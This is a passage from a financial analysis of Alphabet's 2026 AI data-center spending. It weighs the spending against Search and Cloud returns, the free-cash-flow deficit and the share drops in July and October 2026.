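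Alphabet's recent profit growth would pass either test. Excluding fines, operating income was about $7 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or $28 billion at an annual rate. Another year like that would add profit equal to 14% of $200 billion. Even earning 10% on five consecutive years of $200 billion spending would require only about $100 billion more in annual operating income by the end. That is growth of roughly 10% a year, half the recent pace.

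That comparison is generous, however, because it includes profit that Search and YouTube might have earned without the data centers and leaves out the profit lost when old servers retire. The recent growth also came mostly from assets bought before 2026, since depreciation on the 2026 program has barely begun. Excluding fines, operating income fell from $42.3 billion in the second quarter to $41.6 billion in the third.

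### Search and Gemini, where no contract measures the return

When Google uses a server for Search, no customer signs a contract for it, and its contribution to advertising revenue is hard to isolate. Nearly half of Google's machine-learning computing reportedly goes to internal uses like this, so strong Cloud demand can't justify the whole program.

Search revenue grew 19% year over year in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. It barely changed from the second quarter ($63.27 billion) to the third ($63.35 billion), after rising about 4% between the same two quarters a year earlier.

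Queries grew at their fastest rate in five years. Google doesn't publish the rate, but if queries grew 15%, revenue per query fell by nearly 3%. According to EconoTimes, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said lower advertising revenue from AI Mode, the conversational form of Search, slowed growth. He did not say by how much.

Management also blamed currency movements and weaker advertising in some industries, 网易 reports. Currency probably explains a little over one of the five percentage points lost since the second quarter. In July, Ashkenazi expected currency movements to go from adding one point to Alphabet's revenue growth to slightly reducing it, with the effect mainly on Search and YouTube ads. Search growth was also measured against a stronger quarter in 2025.

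Pichai compares the shift to AI with the move to mobile phones more than a decade ago, when Google first improved the product and then worked out how to earn money from it. Google is now placing ads on more AI responses and in more countries. The comparison is reasonable, but it means Google is spending on computing now for advertising revenue it has yet to demonstrate.

AI has improved the advertising business in ways Google can measure. In July, Schindler said advertisers who use Google's AI-powered campaigns get on average 15% more conversions, such as purchases, or more value from them, at a similar return on their spending. Half a million advertisers had adopted AI Max, a tool that finds relevant searches beyond the keywords an advertiser has chosen. This is some evidence of a return, but advertisers who adopt new tools early may differ from the rest, and Google doesn't say how much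 extra revenue it collects from these tools. They may also need much less computing power than AI Mode.

The Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, but there are no figures for its profit. Some users pay through Google One subscriptions, but Alphabet combines that revenue with revenue from YouTube subscriptions, app sales and phones.

The spending may also protect revenue that Google already has. Search earns about $253 billion a year. If AI features keep 10% of that from moving to competitors, they preserve about $25 billion a year, though this would not appear as growth in Search. Protecting this revenue could be the best reason for the internal part of the program, but the effect is almost impossible to check from outside because nobody can observe what Search would have earned without AI. Google could learn more by withholding AI features from a random group of users and comparing their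 spending with that of other users, but it has published no such result.

### Whether the cash deficit is temporary

Management has given no date for free cash flow to recover. Ashkenazi expected it to remain under pressure, and NetEase (网易) notes that the October description of 2027 as a "golden age" for AI-driven productivity did not promise better free cash flow.

Operating cash flow over the twelve months to September was about $180 billion. For free cash flow to break even, operating cash flow would have to rise by 11% if capital spending were $200 billion a year, and by 67% if it were the $300 billion that some analysts expect for 2027. The deficit could end fairly soon if capital spending leveled off, but Alphabet plans to increase it in 2027.

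The longer capital spending keeps rising, the longer investors have to wait before they can tell from cash flow whether the investment is earning the promised returns. A longer deficit would not by itself make the investment a mistake, as the earlier example of a growing company showed.

### How investors reacted

Alphabet's shares fell about 3% in extended trading on July 22. Sophia and Cai report that the shares had been volatile but mostly flat until Ashkenazi announced the new capital spending range. That timing is good evidence that the forecast caused much of the fall, although investors were also worried about a delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro, and adjusted earnings of $2.85 a share were slightly below the $2.89 analysts expected.

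Thomas Monteiro of Investing.com said that reliable cash generators were "now spending more than they bring in" and that the room for error was shrinking. Morningstar disagreed. Its *Alphabet Earnings* (2026) said returns were already visible in Cloud and Search, and Morningstar kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share, though it too expected free cash flow to stay negative for several quarters.

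The Class A shares fell much further on October 29, dropping 12.64% to $283.82, a fifth below the price at which Alphabet had sold new shares in June. A loss of $41 a share on about 12 billion shares is roughly $500 billion. Gerut's estimate of more than $280 billion, after an initial drop of over 11%, is too low for a company then worth about $4 trillion.

Several pieces of bad news arrived together:

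- Search grew 12%, while analysts had expected 15%.
- Revenue and earnings both missed estimates, as Wheatley (2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*, reported.
- The cash deficit widened.
- Ashkenazi repeated that capex would increase significantly in 2027.

Search was probably the main cause, since Alphabet left its 2026 capex forecast unchanged in October and investors already knew about the planned increase for 2027. In July, the shares fell only about 3% on a $15 billion increase in the forecast and the first quarterly deficit.

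Total revenue was $127.6 billion, just below the expected $127.9 billion. But 15% growth in Search would have brought in about $1.7 billion more, so other businesses, probably mainly Cloud, must have beaten expectations by about $1.4 billion. Investors evidently valued a dollar of Cloud revenue less than a dollar of Search revenue. Search has long financed the rest of the company, and slower growth there could mean less cash for data centers and a lower return on the AI inside Search.

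The earnings miss is weaker evidence about AI spending because the loss on shareholdings also lowered earnings. The cash deficit may have made investors less tolerant of weakness in Search. A one-day price change does not show how much of the reaction was to Search and how much was to capital spending, because a weaker Search business also makes the same spending harder to finance.

Analysts differed mainly over whether Cloud could make up for Search. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, was satisfied with Cloud's results but wrote that "the problem is everything else", and described a fear that AI was cannibalizing Search. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives said the Cloud result was the one he had been waiting for and considered it more important than the weaker Search figure. Lango had criticized how Alphabet was paying for the expansion but did not think the company lacked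 customers.
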